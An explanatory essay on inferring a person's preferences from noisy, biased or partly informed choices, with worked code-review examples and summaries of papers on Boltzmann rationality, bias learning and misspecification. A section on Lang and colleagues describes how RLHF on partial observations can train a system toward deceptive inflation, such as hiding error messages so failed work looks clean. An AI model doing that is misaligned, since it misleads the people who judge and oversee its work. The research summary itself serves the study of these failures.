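How the assistant should interpret an instruction also depends on which other instructions the programmer could have given. Doing nothing would comply with "leave the tests alone", but if she had wanted nothing done, she could have said that instead. An assistant that considers the instructions she didn't give will infer that she wants the rest of the code fixed.

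Jeon and colleagues warn that the assistant may get an implicit set of options wrong. Suppose the assistant gives even odds that the programmer likes or dislikes a change in progress, and that letting it continue is 2 units better than stopping it if she likes it and 2 units worse if she doesn't, with β = 1. If she could have stopped the change and didn't, the probability that she likes it rises to 0.88. If she was at lunch, she made no choice, and the probability should stay at 0.5.

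For several responses, Jeon and colleagues multiply the likelihoods and give each kind of response its own β. A careful comparison presumably deserves a higher β than a hurried click on "stop". They also derive the Boltzmann rule in another way, from a satisficing judge whose choices fall short of the best value by ε on average. Among all the choice probabilities that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule is the most random, and a larger ε means a smaller β. (This is a looser idea than Simon's, since his house seller never accepts an offer below his aspiration level.)

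### Sharpness and the scale of value

Choices can't separate sharpness, β, from the scale of value, so the programmer's 88% rate of choosing A determines only the product β(v_A − v_B), which is 2. A value difference of 2 with β = 1 fits this rate as well as a difference of 0.5 with β = 4.

A different β multiplies all of one judge's values by the same positive number, so this ambiguity doesn't change her ranking of options or gambles. For example, the rewrite's expected value of 7 would still be higher than the patch's 3 if both were divided by four. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic for much the same reason.

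They are right only if nothing in the decision is measured on a separate scale. Suppose A would take up a colleague's time, a known loss of 1 unit. If A is otherwise better than B by 2 units, A is still the better choice, but if it is better by only 0.5, B is. RLHF has a similar problem, because developers weigh the reward model's scores against a penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 1 and the original model gives two answers equally often. The trained model will then give the better answer 88% of the time if their scores differ by 2, but only 62% of the time if they differ by 0.5. Developers can tune the penalty by trial and error, which partly makes up for not knowing the scale.

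A better remedy is to include the known quantity in the comparison. The system can offer the programmer a choice between A and B with a $40 credit. If she picks each half the time, A is worth $40 more to her than B, whatever β is. Since she chose A 88% of the time in the original comparison, β is then 0.05 per dollar. The method assumes that money doesn't change how carefully she chooses.

Combining the judgements of several people is harder. Suppose one programmer prefers A by 0.5 and has a β of 4, so she picks A 88% of the time. Her colleague prefers B by 1.5 and has a β of 1, so he picks B 82% of the time. B is better by 1 unit in total. An assistant that assumes β = 1 for both will infer that she prefers A by 2 and he prefers B by 1.5, and it will choose A. It gives her more weight because she is more consistent, although he cares more. Even with the correct β values, adding their preferences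 is valid only if a unit means the same to both of them, which their choices can't establish.

The ranking inferred from a single judge can also be wrong if β differs between options. Suppose a patch would improve the code by 1 unit and a rewrite would improve it by 3, but the programmer judges the patch with β = 1 and the rewrite with β = 0.2. She accepts the patch 73% of the time and the rewrite 65%, so an assistant that assumes a constant β will rank the patch higher.

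### Many explanations for the same behaviour

The comparisons don't rule out a negative β either. If the programmer prefers B by 2 units and β is −1, she picks A 88% of the time, because she tends to choose what she likes less. Everyone would dismiss this explanation, but their reason would have to come from outside the comparisons.

Armstrong and Mindermann turn this problem into a general argument. They treat a person's behaviour as the result of a *reward function* R, which describes what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her *policy* π is what she does in every situation, so p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help.

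Many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. In fact, any reward function fits any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and output that policy. The pairs below would all produce the programmer's verdicts, but they imply very different things about what the assistant should do.

| How she chooses | What she wants | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| She picks what looks best but struggles to check long changes | Sound code | Making good long changes easier to check |
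| She gets what she wants every time | To give exactly the verdicts she gives | Nothing, since she already has it |
| She follows fixed habits, whatever she wants | Nothing in particular | Anything or nothing |
| She chooses as someone with the opposite wants would | Unsound code | Breaking the code |

The first row is the pair most people would find reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like those in the second and third rows "degenerate". They also carry over a result about unknown rewards. Whatever an assistant does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst loss that any behaviour could cause under any reward function.

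*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier essay, gives a smaller example of an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses another button. The switch might be coercive brain surgery that overrides what the agent wants, a release from an annoying social obligation, or a change in which button gives the agent pleasure. The agent's complete program fits all three accounts. One commenter objected that a retractable pen also has a button, and nobody looks for the pen's values. The author replied that many human values behave like this agent, swayed by influences that may or may not be relevant to what people want.

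Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Given the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the programmer's behaviour, a short piece of code can apply the planner to the reward to get her policy, and a few more lines can wrap that policy in a degenerate pair. The degenerate pair is therefore never much more complex than the simplest one. Negating both the planner and the reward also adds very little complexity, so the intended pair and its exact opposite are about equally complex.

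Even if the degenerate pairs are "never much more complex", the intended pair could still be the most probable. A simplicity prior typically halves the probability of an explanation with each extra bit of program. If the intended pair were the simplest and the wrapper took 100 bits, the prior would favour the intended pair by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. The argument therefore also requires the intended pair to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support. They argue that a reasonable account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is and why anchoring seems to affect what she pays for chocolate more than what she pays for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour.

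This support is weak. Human behaviour is very complicated, so an account of human motives can be very complicated too and still be the shortest way to generate it. The failure to find a simple method so far is also not much evidence. Physicists haven't completed their theory of the world, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide in physics.

The result about opposite signs is stronger. An economist may describe a person as maximising reward, while an engineer may describe the same person as minimising cost. Which description is shorter depends on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding the largest item or the smallest. An assistant shouldn't use that difference in length to decide whether to help the programmer or sabotage her.

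### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Most preference learning avoids the problem by restricting the planners it considers. The Boltzmann rule with positive β excludes the judge who chooses what she likes less, so β × (value difference) = 2 implies that A is better. Evans and colleagues allow a short list of biases, such as false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, and infer the biases and the preferences together. If the person's real bias isn't on the list, the method will wrongly attribute its effects to preferences.

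The evaluability model shows how much the inferred preferences depend on such a restriction. The programmer's 10% chance of accepting the rewrite corresponds to log-odds of −2.2. A gain of 7 and a reading penalty of 9.2 would explain it, but so would a harmful rewrite with a gain of −2.2 and no penalty. The assistant can test this by offering the same rewrite on a free afternoon. If she is then much more likely to accept, the penalty seems to reflect reading time, assuming her values were the same on both days. She might also dislike large changes for a good reason, perhaps because her colleagues have to maintain the result. In that case the assistant should respect her preference, and making the rewrite easier to read would not address it.

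Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people want, or about what counts as a mistake, that observation alone can't supply. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Almost everyone calls this a bias, and nobody thinks the buyers wanted their spending to match their social security numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some such assumptions, since they often agree about when others are being irrational. The agreement has limits. In other studies they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and the order of survey questions changed what people said about their own values.

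They also consider examining the reasoning behind a decision, using a hand of poker as an example. Alice holds a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and think Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them. These are opposite preferences, but both lead her to call. Her reasoning would distinguish them, since it depends on the cards if she wants to win and on Bob's manner if she wants to lose. But an observer who could read her mind would still need to know which of her thoughts represented the cards.

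A commenter on the earlier essay suggests inferring preferences from how behaviour changes with practice. If someone eats a cricket instead of a cupcake and cries, but by the fiftieth try reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, he probably wanted the cupcake. This is also a normative assumption, and it would lead to the wrong conclusion about a smoker.

### Learning the errors from known cases

Another approach is to learn how a person errs from tasks where her preferences are already known. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The simulated people used six kinds of planner: a faultless one, two hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted one, and two that misjudged the risk of slipping off course. Each planner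 was used with and without Boltzmann noise, which made 12 simulated people in total.

The method assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner on 7,000 grids with known rewards. They then kept this network fixed and looked for the rewards that best explained the person's moves on another 1,000 grids. They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, with no known rewards, starting from a network trained to plan almost optimally. They scored each method by how much true reward a faultless planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

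| Treatment of the person's errors | Average score over 12 demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assume there are none | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without the near-optimal start, the network predicted the faultless demonstrator's moves on new grids 72.4% of the time, compared with 60% to 64% for the other methods in the table, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless.

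Shah and colleagues attributed their disappointing results to the neural network being only an approximate planner. When they replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal choice, the score for the faultless demonstrator rose from 86.9% to 98.1%. They concluded that approximate planning loses far more accuracy than learning biases gains. Their full results support this conclusion only for the six demonstrators without noise, on all of which the exact planner did better. Noise lowered the exact planner's scores more than the biases did. It scored just 8.7% on the plain Boltzmann demonstrator, and its average over all 12 demonstrators was 71.9%, well below that of the network trained on known rewards.

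For code review, the known cases could be old changes whose merits the team now agrees on. The programmer would judge a few dozen of various sizes, and the assistant would estimate her reading penalty from her mistakes. She might read more carefully in an exercise than in her usual work, which would make the estimate too low. Shah and colleagues simulated all their demonstrators, so their experiment can't show how well a person's errors carry over from one task to another.

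### Why known errors can help

A person who makes errors can reveal more about her preferences than one who never does, provided the observer has a correct model of the errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove this with an example in which one action is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth nothing. A faultless person always takes the first action, whatever θ is, so her choices don't reveal its value. A Boltzmann judge takes the first action with probability σ(βθ). At β = 1, that is 73% if θ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3, so an observer who knows β can work out θ from how often she takes that action.

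The judge's mistakes are her most informative choices. If θ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, a single choice of the worthless action raises the probability that θ is 1 to 0.85. This inference works only because worse mistakes are rarer. If she erred one time in ten no matter how much value she lost, her choices would reveal which action she preferred but not by how much.

Systematic errors can help in the same way. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a driver wants to change lanes and keep up her speed, and an observer must infer which of four weights she places on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer could do no better than guess, giving the true weight a probability of about 0.25. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, while the rest merged between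 two cars. The geometric mean of the observer's probability for the true weight then rose to about 0.50.

Chan and colleagues also simulated 20 small random decision problems and compared several kinds of error with faultless choice. Given enough observations, all but one kind led to better inferences than faultless choice at some level of severity. The exception was a distortion modelled on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which shrinks large gains and losses. Because the comparison used the most helpful severity for each kind of error, it doesn't show that errors help on average. All the results are from simulations, and Chan and colleagues note that benefiting from a person's errors requires a precise model of them. Inferring preferences with a wrong model can be worse than not inferring them at all.

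The programmer's reluctance to read long changes can make her answers more informative to an assistant. Suppose the one-file reorganisation, with its reading penalty of 3.6, is equally likely to gain her 1 unit or 5. A faultless judge would accept in both cases, so the assistant would learn nothing about the size of the gain from a "yes". With the penalty and β = 1, the programmer accepts with probability 0.07 if the gain is 1 and 0.80 if it is 5. Her "yes" therefore raises the probability of the larger gain from 0.5 to 0.92.

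An imperfect judge has this advantage over a faultless one only when the assistant cannot control the question. If the assistant can attach a known drawback to the change, it can ask whether she would still want the change if it took two hours of her time, and then ask about three hours or one, depending on her answer. Each reply from a faultless judge would halve the range of possible values, so ten replies would locate the value of the change to within a thousandth of the original range.

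## What a wrong error model does to the inferred preferences

Suppose the programmer is equally likely to like or dislike a large rewrite, which is worth 4 units to her if she likes it and −4 if she dislikes it. The assistant proposes it and she says no. If the assistant assumes that checking a change takes her no effort and that β = 1, it expects her to reject the rewrite with probability σ(−4), or 0.018, if she likes it, and 0.982 if she dislikes it. After her rejection, the assistant puts the chance that she likes the rewrite at about 2%.

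Now suppose that checking the rewrite has a cost of 5, in the sense of Zhu and colleagues' evaluability model. A programmer who likes the rewrite then faces a net loss of 1 and rejects it with probability σ(1), or 0.731. One who dislikes it rejects it almost every time. An assistant that accounts for this cost puts the probability that she likes the rewrite at 0.731 / (0.731 + 1.000), or about 42%. It learns very little from her rejection, because most programmers would have rejected the rewrite whether or not they liked it.

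| What she does | Chance she likes the rewrite, ignoring the checking cost | Chance she likes it, including the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects it once | 2% | 42% |
| Rejects it on five separate days | About 1 in 500 million | 17% |
| Accepts it | 98% | 99.95% |

Repeating the question makes the first assistant's mistake worse. That assistant will also stop offering small steps towards the same design, even though she could have checked those steps easily and might have wanted them.

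The opposite mistake occurs with a reviewer who approves whatever she can't check. Suppose this default adds 5 to the log-odds of acceptance, so that she almost always accepts a rewrite she likes and accepts one she doesn't like 73% of the time. Her "yes" should raise the assistant's probability that she likes the rewrite only from 50% to 58%, but an assistant that ignores the default will raise it to 98%.

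Zhu and colleagues' simulations included an assistant that ignored the effort of checking proposals. The simulated user wanted one of four finished designs, and the assistant had five proposals in which to reach it. When checking took a lot of effort, this assistant failed in all 200 runs, while the full planner succeeded in 51.5%. The difference isn't evidence of harm from misread rejections, because the user's answers to the failing assistant couldn't have revealed which design she wanted under any error model. That assistant always proposed the option with the highest average value across the four possible preferences, so it kept to early steps that all four designs shared and that were worth the same to every user.

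### One level of sharpness for easy and hard judgements

Many preference-learning systems assume the same β for every judgement. Suppose one long, tangled change is better than another by 2 units, but the programmer compares them with β = 0.2, so she picks the better one 60% of the time. An assistant that assumes β = 1 will infer a difference of 0.4, a fifth of the true one. More comparisons of the same kind will only make it more certain of 0.4.

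Hard comparisons can also spoil what the assistant learns from easy ones. For example, a module might have three versions, each a short edit away from the last and 1 unit better. The programmer compares neighbouring versions with β = 1 and picks the better one 73% of the time. The first and third versions differ by many more lines, so she compares them with β = 0.2 and picks the better one 60% of the time. If the assistant sees each comparison equally often and assumes β = 1 throughout, the best-fitting gaps are 0.46 between neighbours and 0.93 between the first and third versions. It would have found the correct gaps of 1 and 2 if it had discarded the hard comparisons.

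An analyst could notice this mistake, because the fitted values predict that she will choose correctly between neighbours 61% of the time, but she does so 73% of the time. With only one pair of options, the analyst could not check the model this way, because some gap in value between the two options always fits a single percentage exactly.

### Treating a bias as random noise

The assistant that misread the rejection would have done better to ignore it. *Log loss* measures this as the negative logarithm of the probability that a belief assigns to the truth, so lower is better. Averaged over both kinds of programmer and both answers, the log loss is 0.59 for the assistant that includes the checking cost, 0.69 for one that learns nothing and stays at even odds, and 1.48 for the one that leaves the checking cost out.

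Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021. They used simulated people because nobody can check an inferred preference against a real person's true one. In their small random decision problems, an observer used up to 30 of a biased person's actions to infer which of 64 possible combinations of rewards was the true one. When the observer treated the bias as Boltzmann noise with β = 10, its conclusions could be worse than its prior. This harm was much larger than the differences between biases when the observer used the correct model. The wrong model also did badly in their driving simulation.

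In one example, a person on a small grid can walk to either of two rewards. She plans only a few steps ahead, so she goes to the nearer one without considering the farther one. An observer that assumes she considered both infers that the farther reward can't be much better. An assistant could make the same mistake about a programmer who keeps accepting quick patches because she never looks past the current week. It would infer that she cares little about the structure of her code.

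The error model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. So did an observer that confused two forms of short-sightedness, such as by mistaking a steep discount on later rewards for a short planning horizon.

How much an approximate model helps can depend on the direction of its error. An assistant that overestimates the checking cost mostly learns too little from a rejection. In the rewrite example, an assistant that puts the cost at 7 instead of 5 gets a log loss of 0.60, almost as good as the correct model. An assistant that underestimates the cost learns something false from a rejection. If it puts the cost at 3, its log loss is 0.69, and it gains almost nothing from her answer.

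### Estimating sharpness instead of assuming it

Sharpness has a similar asymmetry. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compared the common default of β = 1 with a value fitted to each person. The simulated people moved around grids of coloured squares, where each colour carried a reward. For the calibration, each person gave five responses for each of four known sets of rewards. The system then tried to infer an unknown set from five more responses. Depending on the test, the responses were demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop a robot.

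When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much better decisions than the default β and did about as well as the true β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. The table shows why, with a choice between two options that differ by 2 units.

| Assumed β | Probability of the correct choice | Probability of a mistake | Odds against the truth after one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
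| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 22,000 to 1 |

The odds compare the true preference with its exact opposite, treating both as equally likely at the start. Suppose the judge's real β is 0.2 and she makes this choice five times. About a third of the time, the majority of her choices will point to the wrong preference. An assistant that assumes β = 5 will be almost certain the majority is right even if the split is three to two, while one that assumes β = 0.2 will be only 60% sure after the same split.

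Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side without a good estimate of β. This is sensible when the assistant has only a few answers and the possible values are limited to a narrow range. But with many answers and no limit on the values, a low β exaggerates how much the person cares. If she prefers A by 2 units with β = 1, an assistant that assumes β = 0.2 will eventually infer a preference of 10 units. It will then be willing to spend 9 units of a colleague's time to gain her 2 units.

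A low estimate can also lead a system to ask for the wrong kind of response. In one simulation, people were poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and excellent at comparisons (β = 10). The default of 1 made demonstrations seem more reliable than they were and comparisons less reliable. The correct β was particularly important here for deciding what to ask.

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β still helped with short-sightedness and a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment. It didn't help with optimism, which they modelled as a belief that good outcomes are more likely than they are. The best-fitting β for an optimistic person changed with the rewards, so a value calibrated on one set of rewards didn't work well on another.

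Another kind of failure appeared with extreme short-sightedness. A Boltzmann model could match the person's behaviour closely, but many different sets of rewards gave almost equally good matches. Despite its close match, the fitted model did worse than one with the correct bias.

Seven people took part in a study in the same grid world. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known sets of rewards, using slippery controls that made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where people were nearly always right. The benefit was especially large when the system could choose which kind of response to request. The sample was very small, and participants acted on goals the experimenters had given them rather than their own preferences.

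Lowering β can't correct the direction of a bias, which also limits Horter and colleagues' method for language-model training.

### Options the person never considered

Even when a judge chooses perfectly, an assistant can infer the wrong preferences if it is wrong about which options she was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

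The same thing could happen with a menu of five patches. If the programmer reads only the first two and picks one, an assistant that assumes she read all five will conclude that she rejected the three she didn't read. If it keeps listing the same kind of patch last, it will become more and more certain that she dislikes that kind.

Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of this mistake on four simulated 20-by-20 grids, where the person had to reach a goal and might have to cross lava. She picked the best route from the ones she knew about, and the robot inferred her preferences as if she had chosen from a different set. They measured *regret*, the value the robot lost by assuming the wrong set instead of the right one. Negative regret means the wrong assumption helped.

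| Did she consider the best route? | Routes the robot assumed she considered | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of hers | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of hers and some extra | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of hers and some extra | −0.001 |
| No | All of hers and some extra | 0.228 |
| No | Some of hers and some extra | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the robot's mistake often caused no loss. The average in the last row comes largely from a few very bad runs. The worst of the 24 runs in that row had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of the average.

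In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst of the options the robot assumed she had. In one example, she knew only two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed she could also have taken other routes, all shorter and with less lava, so it inferred that she wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that the average regret is zero if the person makes the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is as likely to occur one way round as the other. Swapping the two sets then reverses the sign of the regret, so gains and losses cancel. This explains the matching numbers in the first two rows. But real assistants will probably err more often in one direction, because an assistant knows everything it put on the screen and the person may have read only part of it.

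They suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. But assuming too large a set caused the mistake with the peanuts. It also caused one in their test of a realistic bias, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and its regret was 0.67. For a menu, a better remedy is to find out which options the person looked at, by asking her or by showing fewer options.

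### Judges who see only part of what happened

A person may consider every option and still not see all of its effects. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Leon Lang and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for RLHF. It assumes that raters choose by the Boltzmann rule, but according to what they believe happened, given the part they could observe.

Suppose the programmer judges two finished changes by their logs. The first is an honest partial fix that prints a warning, and it is worth 1 to her. The second has failed and hidden its error message, and it is worth −2. She sees a clean log and thinks there is an 80% chance that the change worked, which would be worth 3, and a 20% chance of a hidden failure. Her estimate of its value is

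0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2

At β = 1, she picks the change with the hidden failure 73% of the time. If the assistant assumes she saw everything, it will infer that this change is 1 unit better than the honest fix, when it is actually 3 units worse.

Lang and colleagues prove that training on such judgements can produce two kinds of bad behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, the system makes its work look better than it is, for instance by suppressing error messages. In *overjustification*, it gives up real value to make good work more visible, for instance by filling the screen with progress reports that the person does not want.

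Modelling her beliefs correctly would fix the first inference, but it might not reveal all her values. Her choices about clean logs depend only on the average, 0.8 × (value of success) + 0.2 × (value of hidden failure). This average is 2 if success is worth 3 and hidden failure −2, but also if both are worth 2, which would mean she doesn't mind hidden failures. Lang and colleagues show that in some settings the feedback determines the person's values up to a constant, while in others no amount of feedback removes this sort of ambiguity. Here, the assistant could resolve it by showing her a failure openly and asking her to compare it with something else.

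### When a small modelling error stays small

No error model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a nearly correct model can give badly wrong values. For any assumed model and any set of observations of continuous actions, they construct a person whose real choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the assumed ones in every situation, as measured by KL divergence. Yet the squared error in the values the assistant infers for this person is more than half the largest possible.

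The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the assistant happened to observe. As a simpler example, suppose a buyer is either keen or indifferent, and the assistant sees her offer $41.37. In its model, keen buyers make this exact offer once in 10,000 times and indifferent buyers twice, so it concludes that she is probably indifferent, by 2 to 1. In fact, keen buyers offer $41.37 once in 1,000 times, so the evidence favours "keen" by 5 to 1. The model of keen buyers is otherwise almost perfect, with a KL divergence of only 0.0014.

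The example also shows why Hong and colleagues don't expect this to happen often. The tiny flaw in the model reverses the conclusion only if the buyer makes that particular offer, which even keen buyers do only once in 1,000 times. Their second theorem therefore concerns the average error over the data that the person is likely to produce:

average squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

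The bound requires *strong log-concavity* with strength c. Roughly, this means that as an option becomes more valuable to the person, each action's log-probability follows a curve that bends downwards everywhere by at least c. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making the chocolate better should never lead her to choose vanilla.

The condition is more restrictive than it sounds. It fails for the person who takes a longer route to avoid a doughnut shop because she knows she would give in. If doughnuts barely tempted her, she would take the short route and walk past the shop. If they tempted her somewhat, she would take the longer route, and if she loved them enough, she would take the short route and buy one. Her chance of taking the short route therefore falls and then rises again as her liking for doughnuts grows.

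A smaller c also loosens the bound. For a Boltzmann judge with β = 1 who compares two options, the bend in the curve at a value gap of x is σ(x)σ(−x). If the gap can be up to 2 units, c is 0.105 and the multiplier 2/c is 19. If it can be up to 6 units, the multiplier is about 800. At a gap that large, the judge hardly ever errs, so a small mistake about her error rate corresponds to a large mistake about the gap. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the bound on the error itself requires cutting the KL divergence to a quarter.

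Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases can cause, but these bounds can be too loose to be useful. Suppose the person has two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and values each step's reward at 95% of the one before (a discount factor of 0.95). If the assistant assumes a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem guarantees only that the KL divergence is below 320.

Their experiments were more encouraging. They simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping on a grid, people who undervalued later rewards, and players who misjudged the controls of Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. In each case, when the assumed model differed only slightly from the person, the inferred reward was only slightly wrong. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong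 and colleagues trained a network to imitate these players, mixed it with a near-optimal player in varying proportions, and used the mixture as the assumed model. The larger the network's share, the more accurately the system inferred where the player was trying to land.

This last test favours their case because every step moved the model straight towards the players' behaviour. Researchers usually refine an error model by adding one bias at a time, which can make it worse. Suppose the effort of checking a change lowers a reviewer's inclination to accept it by 5, and her trust in the assistant raises it by 5. A model with neither effect predicts her answers correctly. If a researcher adds only the effort of checking, the assistant will overestimate the value of everything she accepts.

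### Errors that leave the inferred values usable

Inferred values can be inaccurate and still lead the assistant to the right action. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which departures from each standard model of human error still allow this. (*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring what someone wants from a sequence of her actions.) If the assistant assumes the Boltzmann rule, the inferred values lead to the right actions as long as the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best one, however she distributes her mistakes among the other actions.

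If a judge picks the worse of two options one time in ten, however large the loss, an assistant that assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 will infer a utility gap of log 9, or about 2.2, between any two options. The sizes of these gaps are wrong, but the assistant will still choose the better option because the judge usually does. If a programmer usually rejects a good rewrite because of its length, the assistant will wrongly conclude that she is better off without it.

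The Boltzmann model is also robust to a wrong β, which only rescales the values, but not to a wrong discount rate or a wrong belief about what the person's actions lead to. Suppose the programmer halves the value of a reward for each week of delay, and she chooses a patch worth 2 today over a rewrite that pays off in three weeks. Her choice shows only that the rewrite's eventual payoff is probably below 16. An assistant that assumes she discounts by 10% a week will put the limit at about 2.7.

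A wrong error model can preserve the ranking of answers and still mislead an assistant that has to weigh risks. Suppose that 20% of raters' verdicts in RLHF are random clicks and the rest follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. A reward model trained without allowing for the clicks will infer a true reward gap of 2 between two answers as 1.4, and a true gap of 6 as 2.2. It ranks the answers correctly but greatly underestimates how bad the worst ones are. Suppose also that one way of answering has a 70% chance of being 2 units better than a safe answer and a 30% chance of being 6 units worse. On average it loses 0.4 units, but according to the reward model it gains 0.3.

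In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate test whether a small error in the behavioural model leads to a proportionally small error in the inferred reward, and conclude that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. This is much more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues' view, but the two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues consider rewards described by a fixed set of parameters, assume that the data determine a single best estimate, and average over likely observations. Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward function and ask what can be guaranteed. Hong and colleagues' assumptions are easier to defend for an assistant learning how burdensome a programmer finds checking and how much she likes tidy code than for a reward model scoring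 any answer to any prompt.

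## Choosing a single proposal: value, acceptance and ease of checking

An assistant that has learned the programmer's values still has to decide what to offer her, because she may turn down the best option it can find.

### The expected-value rule

If the programmer accepts a proposal x, she gets its value, and if she rejects it, she keeps what she has. The expected result of offering x is therefore

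P(accept) × v(x) + P(reject) × v(status quo)

The two probabilities add up to one, so this equals the value of the status quo plus P(accept) × gain, where the gain is how much better x is than the status quo. The status quo is the same whatever the assistant offers, so it only has to compare the products. For a programmer who cares about structure, the figures from the opening example give:

| Proposal | Gain | Chance she accepts | Product |
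|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3 | 0.95 | 2.85 |
| Reorganise one file | 5 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Rewrite | 7 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The one-file reorganisation is a better offer than the rewrite, which an assistant would choose on value alone, or the patch, which it would choose on acceptance alone.

The answer changes if the assistant doesn't know what she cares about. A programmer who only wants the bug gone accepts the reorganisation 30% of the time. Under the evaluability model, with the same reading penalty as before, that acceptance rate corresponds to a gain of about 2.8, so the product of gain and acceptance is 0.83. If the two kinds of programmer are equally likely, the product for the reorganisation averages about 2.4. The patch is then the better offer, because both kinds value it at 3 and accept it 95% of the time, which gives a product of 2.85. The assistant should switch to the reorganisation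 once it is about 64% sure that she cares about structure.

The assistant has to work out the product for each possibility before it averages. Suppose a change is equally likely to be worth 4 or −4 to her, and she can check it easily, with β = 1. Its average gain is zero, and an assistant that multiplied this by her average chance of accepting would conclude that the offer was pointless. But she accepts the change 98% of the time if it is good and 2% of the time if it is bad, so the offer is worth

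0.5 × 0.98 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.02 × 4 ≈ 1.9

The assistant doesn't need to know whether the change is good, because she will usually find out.

So far, the rule doesn't account for the attention she needs to read a proposal. If the attention needed to read the rewrite is worth 1 unit of value to her, it outweighs the expected gain of 0.7, and offering nothing is better than offering the rewrite.

### Good actions that make bad advice

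Doctors and shop managers also receive recommendations that they can ignore. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models such a person with a single number, the *adherence level* θ, which is the probability that she follows the recommendation. Otherwise, she does what she would have done without it.

For a one-off decision, if a person follows the assistant's recommendation with a fixed probability θ and otherwise takes their usual action, the assistant should still recommend the best action. The expected result is θ × (value of the recommended action) + (1 − θ) × (value of the usual action), and the assistant can affect only the first term. The programmer's case is different because her chance of accepting depends on the proposal.

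Even with a constant θ, the best advice can change when one decision leads to another. In an example from Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, a doctor's usual treatment leads to a stable condition worth 1 in every later period. A new treatment is worth an extra 0.1 at the start, but leads to the same condition only with the right follow-up. The doctor isn't used to this treatment, and on her own she would choose a follow-up that leads to −1 in every later period. Each period counts half as much as the one before.

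| How often she follows advice | Expected result of recommending the new treatment |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.55 |
| 95% of the time | 0.50 |
| 90% of the time | 0.46 |
| 50% of the time | 0.28 |
| Never | 0.50 |

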